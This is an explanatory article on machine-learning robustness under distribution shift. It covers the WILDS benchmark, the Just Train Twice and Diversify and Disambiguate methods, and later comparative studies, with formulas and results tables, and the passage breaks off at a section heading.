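# Chelsea Finn's work on distribution shift: WILDS, Just Train Twice, and Diversify and Disambiguate

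## Distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Some shift occurs for almost every deployed model, since hospitals buy new scanners, websites gain users from other countries, and towns in satellite images grow. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the training data, which cannot show how well the model will perform once the data change.

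Chelsea Finn, a machine learning and robotics researcher at Stanford University, has co-authored three widely used works on distribution shift. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led WILDS, a benchmark that measures how much performance models lose under realistic shifts, and Finn is one of its 23 authors. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a training method meant to improve a model's performance on the parts of the data where it does worst, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) deals with training data that fit several different rules equally well. Finn is the last author of both papers, a position that usually marks the senior researcher.

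### Why standard training takes shortcuts

Suppose a developer wants an app that tells dogs from cats and collects 1,000 labeled photos from friends, half of each animal. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average loss on those photos, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose 480 of the 500 dogs stand on grass and 480 of the 500 cats sit indoors. A model that detects only grass gets 960 photos right, or 96%. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

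Average accuracy doesn't show that all 40 mistakes are on indoor dogs and outdoor cats, which the model always gets wrong. A group is a predefined subset of the data that often combines one label with one value of the spurious feature, such as indoor dogs. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which here is zero. ERM penalizes the grass rule only through those 40 photos, so a network that already gets the other 96% right has little left to gain.

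Each friend's photos also form a domain, which is a source of data with its own distribution. For example, one friend has a garden and another lives on the tenth floor. If the app sells mainly to people in flats, its accuracy drops sharply, even though dogs and cats look the same as before.

### Shift as a change of mixture

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give this idea a mathematical form. Every data point has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a domain $d$, and each domain has a fixed distribution $P_d$. Training data and test data are mixtures of the same list of domains with different weights:

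$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

Since the $P_d$ stay fixed, only the weights $q_d$ change between training and test. If no domain has a positive weight in both mixtures, the task is domain generalization. The model must do well on domains that were absent from training, and the usual score is its average performance over the test data. If every test domain also occurs in training but the proportions differ, the change is a subpopulation shift, and the usual score is the model's performance on its worst domain.

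The worst domain is chosen because its error is an upper bound on the model's error for any mixture of the same domains. The error on the test mixture is the weighted average $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} \, \text{err}_d$, which can't exceed the largest single $\text{err}_d$ and equals it when all the weight falls on that domain. Domain generalization has no such guarantee, because training data don't limit the error in an unseen domain unless that domain resembles the old ones. Koh and colleagues therefore use training and test domains of the same kind, such as different hospitals.

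Some real problems combine the two cases. FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images, tests models on images from later years than those they were trained on, and the models must also perform well in every region of the world. These shifts compound, because the differences between regions appear only when the images come from later years. The formula leaves out cases where the model changes its own data, such as when a recommendation system changes what its users click on next.

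### The ten datasets

Koh and colleagues selected their datasets by three criteria, with advice from specialists in each application. The split into training and test data had to cause a large drop in performance and resemble a situation that arises in practice. The data also had to offer what they call leverage, which means several training domains and a record of each example's domain, so that a model could in principle learn to cope with the shift. Without leverage the task would be hopeless, because no model can withstand arbitrary shifts.

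In Camelyon17, the task is to detect whether 96-by-96-pixel patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes contain tumor tissue. The dataset has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing the model's settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. The slides differ between hospitals mostly in how the tissue was stained, so the same kind of tumor can appear in different colors.

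In iWildCam, the domains are 323 camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The model assigns each photo to one of 182 classes, either a species or "empty", and is tested on photos from 48 cameras that are absent from the training set. Each camera always photographs the same background and mostly the same few animals, so a network can learn to associate a background with a species. The metric is macro F1, which averages an accuracy-like score across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

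CivilComments is the benchmark's one pure case of subpopulation shift. The task is to detect toxic comments on online articles, and a comment's domain depends on which of eight demographic identities it mentions. Classifiers tend to learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. One comment correctly labeled non-toxic reads, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Koh and colleagues score toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each identity, which makes 16 groups, and report the lowest accuracy among them.

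### Measuring the drop

The performance drop from a distribution shift is the gap between in-distribution (ID) performance, the score without the shift, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, the score under it. Researchers commonly measure ID performance by testing the model on held-out examples from the training domains, but Koh and colleagues use the GlobalWheat dataset to explain why this can mislead. A model is trained to find wheat heads in photos of European fields and then tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder for any model. If the North American fields were denser, even a model trained on them would score lower there, so the shift would not have caused all of the measured drop.

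The remedy is to hold the test data fixed and change only the training data. Ideally one would train a second model only on the test domains, but these rarely contain enough labeled examples. Koh and colleagues instead add some test-domain data to the training set and score the resulting model on the remaining test data. They managed this for four of the ten datasets in their main results. The table gives the ERM scores, which date from 2021, when the benchmark appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

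| Dataset | Task | Domain | Score | ID | OOD | Same test distribution for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | species in a photo | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | no |
| Camelyon17 | tumor in a tissue patch | hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | no |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | yes |
| OGB-MolPCBA | lab results for a molecule | molecular scaffold | average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | no |
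| GlobalWheat | wheat heads in a field photo | place and time | accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | yes |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment | identity mentioned | worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | no |
| FMoW | land use from a satellite | year and region | worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | yes |
| PovertyMap | wealth from a satellite | country, urban or rural | correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | yes |
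| Amazon | stars given in a review | reviewer | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 | no |
| Py150 | next token in Python code | code repository | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | no |

Some of the six datasets marked "no" deserve less suspicion than others. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the many domains in iWildCam and Py150, so the test domains should be about as hard as the training domains. But macro F1 on iWildCam still depends on which species appear in a split. It fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

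In a separate check on Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and scored the model on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift accounts for at least about 12 points of the 23-point drop, and probably more, since one slide provides little training data. The measured drop also depends on how one chooses the model's settings. Koh and colleagues chose them by performance on the fourth hospital; choosing by performance on the training hospitals would have given 98.7% accuracy in-distribution and 65.8% out-of-distribution.

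CivilComments is the weakest case for attributing a drop in accuracy to distribution shift. Accuracy is 92.2% on average over all comments and 56.0% on the worst of 16 groups, but some groups may be harder to classify than others. Training methods that give more weight to small groups still recover a good part of the difference, so at least that part comes from the proportions in the training data.

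### Methods that should have helped

Koh and colleagues tested three existing training methods that use domain labels to counter distribution shift. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs from domain to domain. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst domain instead of the average loss.

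CORAL, IRM and group DRO did not clearly beat ERM on nine of the ten datasets. On Camelyon17, CORAL reached 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ERM, and results for all four varied widely between training runs. On iWildCam, CORAL was slightly ahead with 32.8, while IRM scored 15.1. The exception was CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved it, to about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their code sampling the small groups more often, not to the methods' penalties.

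The comparison gave ERM an advantage. Koh and colleagues tuned the general training settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, for which they searched over at most a few penalty weights. They also applied CORAL and group DRO outside the settings these methods were designed for. One could therefore suspect that fairer tuning would change the result.

Later work with equal tuning supports it only in part. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on six datasets outside WILDS that combine, for example, video and sound. They gave ERM and eight specialized methods the same search over settings, and concluded that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements. That fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, better than those on detecting faults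 in electric motors, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Rankings also changed between tasks, and a method that led on kitchen videos came last on motors. A model trained directly on the target domains scored 99.9% on the motor task, so most of ERM's shortfall there remained even with the best method.

### What the size of the drops means

WILDS includes only shifts that cause large drops in performance, so it shows that such drops occur under realistic conditions but not how common they are. Koh and colleagues also report shifts they left out. In BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, they found no substantial drop across changes of weather, time or place when models identified which kinds of object appear in an image, though other researchers had found drops on harder tasks with the same images. Several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops in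 performance.

Selection also affected results within individual datasets. Koh and colleagues picked the Camelyon17 test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. On the fourth hospital, also absent from training, the same models averaged 84.9%, compared with 70.3% on the test hospital. The 84.9% is somewhat inflated because the fourth hospital was also used to choose the models, but the drop from 93% to 70% still reflects a hard case rather than a typical new hospital.

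A more instructive omission from WILDS is a dataset of police stops under New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. (Koh and colleagues state that they oppose the policy, and any machine learning version of it, as discriminatory.) Models did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others, which looks like a subpopulation shift, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not shrink the disparities. These groups were also not rare, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

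An unequal result is not by itself evidence of distribution shift. If more suitable training data would not remove the inequality, a better training algorithm of the kind WILDS was built to test will not help much either.

### Unlabeled data and the passage of time

One natural response to a shift is to collect unlabeled data from the new domain, which avoids paying for labels. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, including Finn (2021), added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets. The labeled data and the scoring stayed the same, so earlier results remain directly comparable, according to the WILDS website. Most methods that used the extra data did no better than ERM.

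Camelyon17 was the main exception. Random changes to the training images, including their colors, raised ERM's score from 70.8% to 82.0% without new data, and SwAV, a method that first learns features from unlabeled patches, reached 91.4%. The color changes imitate differences in staining, so they worked largely because people already understood the shift. On FMoW, the best method scored only 37.8%, compared with 34.8% for ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues gave ERM the true labels for the extra FMoW images, it scored 58.7%. The images evidently contained useful information that the methods failed to extract without labels.

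The WILDS paper also qualifies the success of group DRO on CivilComments. An ERM baseline that only balanced toxic and non-toxic comments achieved most of the same improvement, with a worst-group accuracy of 66.6% compared with group DRO's 70.0%.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with Finn as last author, covers distribution shifts over time. Models are trained on earlier data and tested on later data, across five datasets and six tasks. In one task, a network classifies gender from American high school yearbook portraits. When it is trained on portraits up to 1970, its accuracy falls from 98.0% to 79.5% on later ones, as hairstyles and clothes change. None of the 13 training methods consistently beat ERM. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six ERM drops in the results average about 11.5 points. Yao and colleagues also included only datasets with a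 substantial drop, and they measured ID performance on the training years, so the earlier cautions about selection and about the wheat fields apply here too.

### Scores since 2025

The models of 2021 were small by today's standards and had little or no prior training. Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on vast amounts of web data and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task. Researchers still use WILDS datasets to test new methods. For instance, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses FMoW and iWildCam to evaluate a method that weights separate classifiers by how closely their training domains resemble the new one.

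In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) used iWildCam to fine-tune versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web. Their method keeps the model's outputs on altered copies of the training photos close to those of the original CLIP, and keeps its predictions stable under such alterations. The best version scored a macro F1 of 51.7 on familiar cameras and 39.3 on new ones. Both scores are higher than ERM's 47.0 and 31.0 in 2021, but a gap of 12 points remains. In plain accuracy the gap is under three points, 81.1% against 78.3%, which again suggests that the drop in F1 comes largely from the rarer species.

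The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues describe a different split, with 91 test cameras instead of the 48 in WILDS. Pretraining alone was not enough, since ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model scored only 22.3 on new cameras, below the 2021 figure. CLIP is old and small by 2026 standards, and stronger models may well do better.

Pretraining may also mean that the test domains are no longer new to the model. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that web-scale training data may already cover many domain generalization benchmarks, in which case good scores overstate robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, and tested it on 33 other datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet, the worse the model did, with a correlation of −0.76.

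They then tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a benchmark of photos, sketches and paintings. Accuracy on its sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. Because the procedure damaged the model's general ability, the experiment is only a rough guide to how an uncontaminated CLIP would perform.

For iWildCam, the evidence is mixed on whether CLIP's pretraining had already exposed it to the task. Without fine-tuning, the CLIP model in Yuan and colleagues' tests scored a macro F1 of 11.0 on the test cameras, so it had learned little of the task from the web. But the photos come from a public collection, and CLIP may have trained on some of them, from both training and test cameras. If it did, the test cameras were not new to the model, and the drop on a newly installed camera could exceed 12 points.

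## Group robustness and Just Train Twice

In the WILDS tests, group DRO did best on CivilComments, but it needs a group label for every training example. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to get most of that benefit without those labels. Their method, JTT, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong.

### Worst-group error and group DRO

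The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers made by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the images correctly. A network that Liu and colleagues trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but it classified only 72.6% of waterbirds on land correctly.

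Worst-group error is one minus worst-group accuracy. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$, it is

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) \neq y \mid g\right].$$

ERM does little to reduce this number, since waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images. Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa, Koh and two co-authors published in 2019, instead minimizes

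$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{with} \quad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Dividing by $n_g$ removes the effect of group size, so 56 images can matter as much as 3,498. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups whose loss is currently high.

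Computing these averages requires knowing the group of every training example, and labeling the groups is expensive. CivilComments has about 269,000 training comments, and checking each one for eight identities would take more than two million yes-or-no judgments. Someone must also know beforehand that mentions of identity are the feature to worry about.

### Training twice

JTT replaces the group labels with the errors of a deliberately undertrained model:

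1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Put every training example that this model misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Make a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and use only this one.

Copying the examples amounts to minimizing a weighted loss:

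$$\sum_i w_i \, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first model must stop training early because a large network can eventually memorize the exceptions too, which would leave the error set empty. Early in training, networks tend to learn the easy pattern, here the background, so their mistakes fall mostly on images that don't fit it. The training data must include some of these images, or there is nothing useful to upweight. On Waterbirds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped with much shorter or longer training. On CelebA, a much larger dataset of celebrity photos, a single epoch was best.

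Keeping the error set fixed also helps. CVaR DRO, an older method that needs no group labels in training, minimizes the loss on the hardest fraction of examples and reselects that fraction at every step. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for JTT. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 epochs, its accuracy fell to 77.1%, but recomputing it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. They had no theory of why a fixed set works better.

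### Inside the error set

Liu and colleagues afterwards used the true group labels to see which Waterbirds images the first model had misclassified. The error set contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, a recall of 87.5%. These images made up 19.1% of the set (its precision), so the set had about 257 images.

Just Train Twice also reports each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. The error-set counts below follow from those figures, and the last column follows from the upweighting factor chosen for Waterbirds, $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$.

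| Group | Training images | ERM test accuracy | Images in error set (approx.) | Share of training data | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 136 | 22% | 48% |

Upweighting nearly removes the link between background and label. In the original data, 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with 2% of those with land backgrounds. In the new training set the figures are 68% and 56%.

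About half of the error set are waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. This group's enrichment is 2.40. Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance is the cause, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and an undertrained model therefore tends to predict "landbird". JTT thus also corrects the label imbalance, and on Waterbirds it overcorrects, raising waterbirds to 64% of the data.

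This side effect accounts for a good part of the benefit. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the images where bird and background don't match, it was just 75.9%. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point. So the number of images from each group matters, but it hardly matters which ones they are.

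On CivilComments, JTT does little more than balance the labels. Toxic comments make up 11% of the training data. Groups of toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data. If the error set contained all the toxic comments and nothing else, they would be 8.8 times as common, so the first model evidently classified almost everything as non-toxic.

### Results on four datasets

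The other two datasets in the main comparison are CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because fewer than 1% of the training photos show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are the spurious feature, because they occur mostly in contradictions.

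| Dataset | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Share of gap closed by JTT | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% | 95.6 | 88.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% | 92.6 | 91.1 |

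Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over four datasets on which the share varies widely. The 95% share on CivilComments somewhat overstates JTT's success, because group DRO can't handle the 16 overlapping groups used for scoring and had to use four coarser ones. On MultiNLI, where JTT closed less than half of the gap, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, so JTT mostly upweighted examples from other groups.

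JTT lowers average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points across datasets, and by 7.6 points on CelebA. Group DRO, which trains with group labels, loses only 2.7 points on CelebA and does better on the worst group, so training without those labels reduces both average and worst-group accuracy.

### Group labels for tuning

JTT uses no group labels to adjust a model's weights, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). They chose the values by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are below ERM's in the table, though those ERM models were also tuned with group labels. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a newer method,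 lists JTT in two rows, with 81.1% on CelebA when validation group labels are available and 40.6% when they are not.

The validation set can be small. JTT still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images (119), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 photos) was enough.

These small sets are more informative than their size suggests, at least for Waterbirds. Its validation images split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, unlike its training images. A set of 119 images drawn like the training data would probably include only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to estimate accuracy for that group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods, including group DRO but not JTT, with validation data as skewed as the training data. They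 found that the scarcity of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable. Labeling the groups by hand was often infeasible, and an automated tool worked poorly when groups were very small.

### Simpler rivals

The ERM baseline in *Just Train Twice* was probably too weak. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, again choosing among them with group-labeled validation data. Averaged over the same four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM and 74.1% for JTT, compared with 61.3% and 77.4% in Liu and colleagues' results. The largest change was on CelebA, where ERM rose from 47.2% to 79.7%.

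Idrissi and colleagues also tried sampling each label equally often, which needs neither group information nor a first model. This method averaged 76.2% and trained about twice as fast as JTT. Without group labels in the validation set, the averages fell to 63.1% for this method, 57.9% for ERM and 54.4% for JTT.

The comparison is not decisive, because JTT's score on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs, and JTT had six settings to tune within the same 50 trials, while ERM had four. Still, because so much of JTT's error set reflects label imbalance, the extra stage probably adds little on these datasets beyond what careful tuning and balanced labels provide.

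If group labels are available for training, balancing is again hard to beat. Idrissi and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, and reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for the best balancing method.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, questioned whether the whole network needs retraining. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM. When they tested it on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so it had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal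 numbers from each group.

DFR scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, ahead of JTT's published results on all four. It trains on the group-labeled validation examples, which JTT uses only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should train on them, which seems reasonable. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious features.

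Researchers still include JTT in comparisons, usually as a baseline. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list it at 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, while their method reaches 90.9% and 90.4%. Their method gives more weight to training examples that resemble group-labeled validation examples with the same label, so, like JTT, it needs group labels for validation data.

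Jo and colleagues also point out that wrong labels can spoil any method that relies on a model's errors. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 480 images would be mislabeled. A first model that had learned the background rule would fail to predict most of these labels, so JTT would copy those images 100 times each, along with about 49 waterbirds on land. With 30% of the labels flipped, AFR, a method that upweights examples with a high loss, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

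They didn't run JTT with flipped labels, and their one relevant result for it is milder. On a dataset of colored digits where a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, JTT scored 67.3% on the worst group and ERM scored 3.4%.

The rankings may also depend on the small number of groups in the standard datasets. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) reran JTT, ERM, group DRO and four balancing methods on images from up to 12 classes, which they had redrawn in up to 12 styles. Simple balancing remained competitive, but the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew.

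### Describing the mistake in words

All of these methods assume that someone has already identified the spurious feature, if only to label a validation set. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), which has Finn as last author, lets people find it by looking at a trained model's mistakes. The user sees validation images of one class, split into those the model got right and those it got wrong, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For a bird classifier, the answer might be "forest".

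The remaining steps are automatic. CLIP, the image-and-text model from the WILDS comparisons, scores how well each training image of that class matches the phrase, and a threshold splits the images into two subsets. Clarify then retrains the last layer to minimize the larger of the two subsets' average losses. This is the group DRO objective, with groups defined by a few words instead of thousands of labels.

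Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people without special expertise, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.4% with ERM to an average of 69.8%, and on CelebA from 31.1% to about 84%. Group DRO with full labels scored 81.3% and 89.2% with the same network. Some participants also noticed that the CelebA model failed on "dirty blonde" and bleached hair, which the standard groups don't cover.

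The averages are somewhat inflated because they count only each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked by worst-group accuracy, a measure that requires group labels. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. Part of the gain on CelebA again comes from label balance, since ERM with balanced labels already reached 65.8%.

Clarify is more distinctive on data where nobody has defined any groups. Lee and colleagues used it themselves on ImageNet and found 31 consistent failures, such as recognizing sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Clarify can only address mistakes that a person can describe in a short phrase and that CLIP can recognize, so it is a poor fit for specialized images such as medical scans. It also needs validation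 images that the model gets wrong, because otherwise the user has no errors to describe.

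## Underspecification and Diversify and Disambiguate

A model can classify every available example correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for cows and camels. In the training photos every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a model that recognizes the animal and a model that recognizes the ground both score 100%. One labeled photo of a cow in the desert would show which rule the developer intends.

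This is underspecification, the condition in which several different rules fit the training data equally well. Lee and colleagues define it through the set of near-optimal functions,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid L_S(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function the network can represent, $L_S(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on the source data (the labeled data used for training), and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The animal rule and the ground rule both belong to this set even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. More labeled data from the same source wouldn't separate them, because all members of the set give nearly the same answers on source data. They can differ on target data, which come from the distribution where the model will be used.

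The problem is harder than the one JTT addresses. In the ordinary Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 training images break the link between bird and background, and JTT and group DRO depend on them. Lee and colleagues removed all 240, so the background predicted every training label. With no counterexamples to upweight, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 26.5% and group DRO's was 47.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

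### Why training runs can agree and be wrong

In WILDS, repeated training runs of the same model hardly differ on new data, so comparing runs would do little to detect underspecification there. Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points out-of-distribution (OOD) and 2.0 points in-distribution, leaving out two datasets whose OOD scores come from small groups. They suggest that having several training domains in each dataset may have narrowed the range of rules a model could learn.

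However, low variation is weak evidence that the runs have found the right rule. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, and separate runs share this simplicity bias. In an extreme case from *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) joined handwritten digits to photos of vehicles, so that in training a 0 always came with one kind of vehicle and a 1 with the other. In the test images, the digit was random and the label depended only on the vehicle. ERM scored 50.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, so the runs had all learned to rely on the digit, which was useless at test time.

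For the same reason, an ordinary ensemble, which combines several independently trained models, offers little protection. Its members may all have learned the same shortcut.

### How DivDis works

Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, trains one network to produce several different rules and then uses a few labels to choose among them. The network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, that each give a separate prediction. The method needs unlabeled target data in addition to the labeled source data.

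1. Train every head to predict the source labels correctly.
2. At the same time, penalize statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on the target data.
3. Keep each head's overall proportions of predicted labels on the target data close to an expected value, such as the proportions in the source data.
4. After training, find the target examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label them, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them.

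The first three steps happen together, by minimizing

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

$L_{\text{fit}}$ is the usual classification loss on the source data. $I$ is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The last term measures how far a head's label proportions, $p(\hat{y}_i)$, are from the expected ones, $p(y)$. Without it, a head could make $I$ zero by predicting "cow" for every target photo, without learning anything useful. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

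In the cow and camel example, one head can become an animal classifier and the other a ground classifier. They then disagree about a cow in the desert, and a person can label that photo to show which head is right. Labeling randomly chosen photos also works but wastes effort on those where the heads agree. On a dataset of joined digits and vehicles like the one above, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues chose the image the heads disagreed on most, while random selection worked with 32.

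### What the penalty rewards

Diversify and Disambiguate makes its heads differ by minimizing the mutual information between their predictions on the target data. Rewarding every disagreement instead could produce a head that always gives the opposite answer to another, and such a head would depend on exactly the same features. With two labels, each head's answer would then determine the other's, so their mutual information would be high and the training objective would penalize them.

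Suppose each head predicts "cow" for half of the target photos, and the two disagree on a share $r$ of them, equally often in each direction. Both say "cow" on a share $(1-r)/2$ of the photos and both say "camel" on another $(1-r)/2$, while each kind of disagreement has a share of $r/2$. If the heads were independent, all four shares would be a quarter. The mutual information is

$$I = \ln 2 + r \ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

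Independent heads disagree half the time ($r = 1/2$) and have a penalty of 0. The penalty reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when the heads are identical ($r = 0$) or exactly opposite ($r = 1$). It therefore favors heads whose predictions are independent, as we would expect if one head used the animal and the other used the ground in photos where the two are unrelated.

That last condition matters because without it, the diversity penalty pushes the heads away from the right answer. If only 10% of the target photos show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the two correct rules disagree on 10% of the data and get a penalty of about 0.37. A pair of heads that disagreed on half of the photos would get a penalty of 0, even though some of their disagreements would be on ordinary cows on grass. The loss on the source data discourages those disagreements, because such photos resemble the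 training photos, but they still lower the diversity penalty.

### Results under complete correlation

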